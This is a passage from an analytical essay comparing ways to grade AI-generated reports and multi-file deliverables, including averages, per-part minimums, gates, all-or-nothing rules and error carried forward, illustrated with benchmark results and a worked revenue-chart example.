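It is tempting to read the gap as the cost of inconsistency, but consistency was not the weakest part of the final packages. These are the lowest and highest system averages for each target:

| Grading target | Lowest system | Highest system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of individual files | 38.1 | 65.7 |
| Consistency between files | 50.9 | 73.0 |
| Acceptance of the package | 56.1 | 74.3 |

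The individual files did worst. Some of their faults may still be corrections the agent failed to carry through, because file quality includes whether a file contains the revisions it should. The wrong payment could count as a fault in file quality, since the note and the schedule are in the same workbook.

The two stages also use different criteria. The subtasks are graded on 3,828 criteria. The final grade reuses 1,150 of them and adds 313 on consistency and 172 on acceptance. If the reused criteria are harder than the rest, the final score will be lower even if the files haven't changed. Comparing both stages on the 1,150 shared criteria would be fairer, but Liu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

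The scoring rules sometimes add to the gap. Some faults set a project's final score to zero, and two of the 77 final scores are exactly zero, presumably for this reason. Without those two projects, Kimi's gap would shrink from 11.3 to 8.0 points and GLM's from 18.5 to 15.3.

So the gap reflects more than lost consistency. But it appears in 69 of the 77 combinations of system and project, and four of the eight exceptions come from one quantitative finance project. High subtask scores are weak evidence that the final package is good, whatever causes the gap.

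A package can be consistent and still score low on acceptance. Claude's package for the fraud investigation scored 100 for consistency and 88.8 for file quality, but only 60 for acceptance, partly because it didn't make clear what had to happen between review and publication.

### A minimum score that hardly mattered

Results from shorter tasks suggest that a good average can usually be trusted. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 77 everyday jobs, such as planning a trip or comparing products. A model judge scores each component of the result from 1 to 5. To pass, a result needs a weighted average of at least 85% and no component score below 3.

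The minimum is meant to stop strong components from hiding a bad one, but high averages seldom hid a bad component in the 1,463 runs. Removing the minimum raised the pass rate only from 31.72% to 32.06%, a difference of five runs.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. A passing average of 85% is 4.25 out of 5, and a task has about four components. If four components have equal weight and one scores 1, the average can't exceed 4. If one scores 2, the result can pass only if the other three all score 5. Requiring an 85% average therefore already rejects most of the results that a minimum score for each component would reject. But in a report with 20 equally weighted components, one could score 1 and the average could still be 96%. With final scores of 40 to 65, as in DeliverBench, even more of the files could be bad.

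Some components in EverydayBench are tables or files, while others are qualities of the whole answer rather than distinct parts like a chart or a passage of text. For a user who wants to buy a cabin and rent it out, one component tests whether the agent noticed that the city restricts such rentals. An agent can miss this restriction without causing errors in any other component.

The benchmark tests agreement between parts only to a degree. Programs check some of it, such as whether different fields match, and pass their findings to the judge, but a mismatch can't fail a task by itself. In 308 runs by four of the best configurations, the judge took points off 43 components mainly because numbers, statuses or files disagreed, so at most 14% of those runs were affected. In a run by a cheaper configuration, the data file named one speaker for a workshop, but the accompanying document was about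 someone else.

### Averages, minimums, gates and all-or-nothing rules

When a grade is a weighted average, an answer can fail an essential criterion and lose few points. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics written by experts and had a panel of five simulated experts decide which criteria were essential. They calculated that an answer that failed only the lowest-weighted essential criterion would keep 95% of the points on average.

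In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, criteria that the panel ranked as less essential tended to carry more points. The panel consisted of personas played by a language model, so the people who wrote the rubrics may have had good reasons for their weights.

Requiring a minimum score for each part limits how far good scores on other parts can make up for a bad one. This works only if each part's score reflects its worst fault, and not just, for example, the share of bars in a chart that are correct.

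A *gate* is a requirement that sets a report's total score to zero if the report fails it. *FinReportBench* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adopted gates after a pilot study in which three finance professionals gave all 75 generated reports the lowest possible rating, although the prose was generally fluent. The professionals first checked whether a report was deliverable, then whether it looked like institutional research, and only then whether the details were complete.

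The benchmark follows the same order. Its gate consists of four checks that the report is visible, readable, continuous and unbroken. For a report that passes,

*S* = 100 × (*g*₁ + (*S*₁ / 100) × *g*₂) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

Here *g*₁ and *d*₁ are the points earned and available for looking like institutional research, *S*₁ is *g*₁ as a percentage of *d*₁, and *g*₂ and *d*₂ are the points earned and available for completeness. Suppose a report gets 10 of 20 points for looking like institutional research and 60 of 80 for completeness. Because *S*₁ is 50%, the completeness points count for half, and the total is 40 instead of the 70 that simple addition would give.

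This gate tests the file, not the numbers in it, so a legible chart with a bar at the wrong value still passes. It also rarely changed a score, because eight of the nine models averaged at least 97% on each of the four checks.

The strictest rule gives credit only if every part is correct. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (Ren, Feng et al., 2026) applies this rule to individual requirements in sets of up to 24 designs. If a name has to appear on three posters and one of them has it wrong, the agent gets no credit for that requirement.

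Some grading rules fall between proportional credit and all-or-nothing grading. They give extra credit for getting related things right together. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) examines a Vietnamese national exam that works this way. Two candidates can judge the same share of statements correctly and still get different marks, presumably because one made their mistakes in fewer questions. On the 2025 history exam, the difference between this scheme and proportional credit was enough to separate the 90th percentile from the 77th.

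A model judge can pass faulty work even when it has a rubric. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, gave a model judge 312 spreadsheets, each with fewer than 80% of the relevant cells right. With a rubric that a model had written from the task and the original spreadsheet, the judge passed 42.6% of them. With a rubric that also drew on sample solutions, it still passed 29.5%. Spreadsheets are hard to grade partly because two errors can cancel out and leave a correct total.

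### Error carried forward

School examiners have long had to grade correct work that is based on a wrong number. Under a rule called *error carried forward*, a student who makes a mistake can still earn marks for later steps that are correct given that mistake. According to Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*, the rule prevents a student from losing marks more than once for one mistake, but it applies only where the mark scheme allows it. Under the same guide, however, a physics student who misses certain method marks can't get any of the marks that depend on them.

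*Notes and guidance* (2024), from the British exam board AQA, describes a student who correctly calculates 12.5 but swaps two digits when copying it into the next step, writing 15.2. The student gets all three marks for method and loses only the one for the final answer. A student who makes a mistake in part (a) of a question can sometimes still get full marks for part (b).

Exam software can apply the rule automatically. Inspera's *Applying Error Carry Forward in Numerical simulation and Symbolic math questions* describes how the program first compares an answer with the correct one. If they differ, it recalculates the expected answer from the value the candidate entered earlier, and gives partial or full credit for a match.

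In a chemistry exam described in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), teaching assistants rechecked later steps by hand using the student's wrong value, and typically gave full credit if the strategy was right. *RefGrader* (2025) applies part of this method to mathematical proofs, instructing AI graders to trace where a proof reuses each error before they give partial credit.

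A grader could treat a generated report the same way. If the third bar of the revenue chart reaches 74 and the text gives the year's total as $210 million, the text is correct given the chart, which points to a fault in the chart. A total of $200 million would fit neither the chart nor the table, so something also went wrong in the writing or the arithmetic. Without this distinction, a developer would see a wrong chart and wrong text and might try to fix both the plotting and the writing.

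However, the method overstates how usable the report is. An exam measures what a student can do, and a student who correctly adds up the wrong numbers has still shown that they can add. But someone reading a report wants to know the company's revenue, and $210 million is wrong regardless of how the model arrived at it.

Error carried forward can also be too lenient on the writing model. If the model had both the correct table and the chart, it could have detected the conflict, but this method would not penalize it for missing it. The grader also has to establish that the text came from the chart, which may require planting an error.

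### The revenue report under each rule

This example adds a correct table to each of the two versions of the revenue report that had consistency scores of 17 and 92. Both versions have the chart with the bar at 74. The first version's three sentences were written from the table, and all are true. The second version's text was written from the chart and repeats the error in two of its three sentences.

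The table, chart and text have equal weight, and each part's score is the percentage of its items that are correct. The table scores 100, and the chart scores 75 because three of its four bars are correct. The text scores 100 in the first version and 33 in the second.

| Rule | True text | Text that repeats the error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 92 | 69 |
| Average of at least 85, no part below 60 | Pass | Fail |
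| Gate: the file is readable | 92 | 69 |
| Gate: every bar matches the data | 0 | 0 |
| Everything correct | Fail | Fail |
| Error carried forward | 92 | 92 |

The average puts the two versions in the right order, but it gives 92 to a report whose chart shows a fall in revenue that never happened. Using the minimum wouldn't fail the report either, because the chart's grade of 75 is above 60. If the grader had given the chart 0 for showing a false trend, the report would have averaged 67 and failed. The way each part is graded can matter as much as the rule that combines the grades.

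The strict rules catch the chart but give both versions the same grade, even though one needs only one correction and the other needs three. Error carried forward also gives them the same grade, but for the opposite reason.

A discount like the one in FinReportBench would work badly here. If the chart's 75% reduced the points for the text, the version with true sentences would fall from 92 to 83, even though the model never used the chart to write them. A fault in one part should lower the score of another only if the second part depends on the first.

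### Should a harmless chart error fail a report?

The faulty chart may not matter in the version with true text. A manager who only wants to know whether revenue exceeded $150 million will get the right answer from either the text or the chart. The error also takes only a minute to fix. Kong, Liu and Karahalios found that readers tend to remember the message in a chart's title better than what the chart shows, so a true sentence above the chart gives some protection.

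Strict rules can also make a test useless for comparing systems. When Huang and colleagues raised the required average to 95%, only 7.38% of runs passed, and two configurations passed no tasks. They also don't let a single failed check fail a whole task, because a problem such as a cited web page that won't load may hardly affect the result.

The best argument for failing the report is that charts get separated from their text. Someone may paste this one into a presentation without the sentence that contradicts it. Another program may read the bars and calculate with them, much as the spending schedule in DeliverBench was still calculated from the old payment. Even a reader who notices the contradiction has to go back to the spreadsheet, which the report was supposed to make unnecessary.

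Whether to fail the report depends largely on what "harmless" means. A bar drawn at 48 barely changes the chart, and failing a report for it would be excessive for almost any use. A bar at 74 makes the third quarter look like the best and the fourth look like a collapse. That error is harmless only to someone who doesn't look at the chart or doesn't care about the trend. It seems reasonable to fail the report if it is going to a board, the public or another program, and to accept it as a draft if a person will check the charts anyway.

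A developer comparing two systems has less reason to choose a single pass mark, because they don't know who will use the reports. Publishing several measures lets each user apply their own standard.

### A format for reporting results

Which of two systems scores higher can depend on what is measured. When Ren and colleagues tested their own system against Codex, both with GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex delivered slightly more of the requested files (98.1% against 97.3%) and its designs were slightly more consistent in features such as colour and lettering (89.8 against 87.7 out of 100). But Codex met 78.1% of the factual requirements, while their system met 92.5%.

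For reports with charts, four kinds of result would cover most needs. This example uses invented figures for 200 reports by one system:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Component scores | The chart is correct in 180 reports and the text in 190. |
| Joint success rate | Both are correct in 180 reports (90%). |
| Consistency | The chart and text agree in 188 reports, but in 8 of these both are wrong. |
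| Severity | Of the 20 reports with errors, 9 have wrong values that change no conclusion, 7 show a false trend or comparison, and 4 give a wrong answer to the user's main question. |

The consistency figure separately lists reports whose chart and text agree but are both wrong, so the system gets no credit for errors that spread from the chart to the text.

Severity should depend on how an error affects the conclusions, not just on its size, so the grader has to know the user's question in advance. Reading 47 as 50 would belong in the most serious group if the user asked whether revenue reached the $185 million target, but in the mildest if the user asked whether it exceeded $150 million.

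A list of the individual errors would make these totals more useful. The entry for the misdrawn bar could record that the chart shows 74 instead of 47, that the code contains the right number, and that two sentences are false as a result, though both are correct given the chart. If the list records error carried forward in this way, the developer would know to fix the drawing first and then have the model write the text again. The false sentences would still get no credit in the scores.
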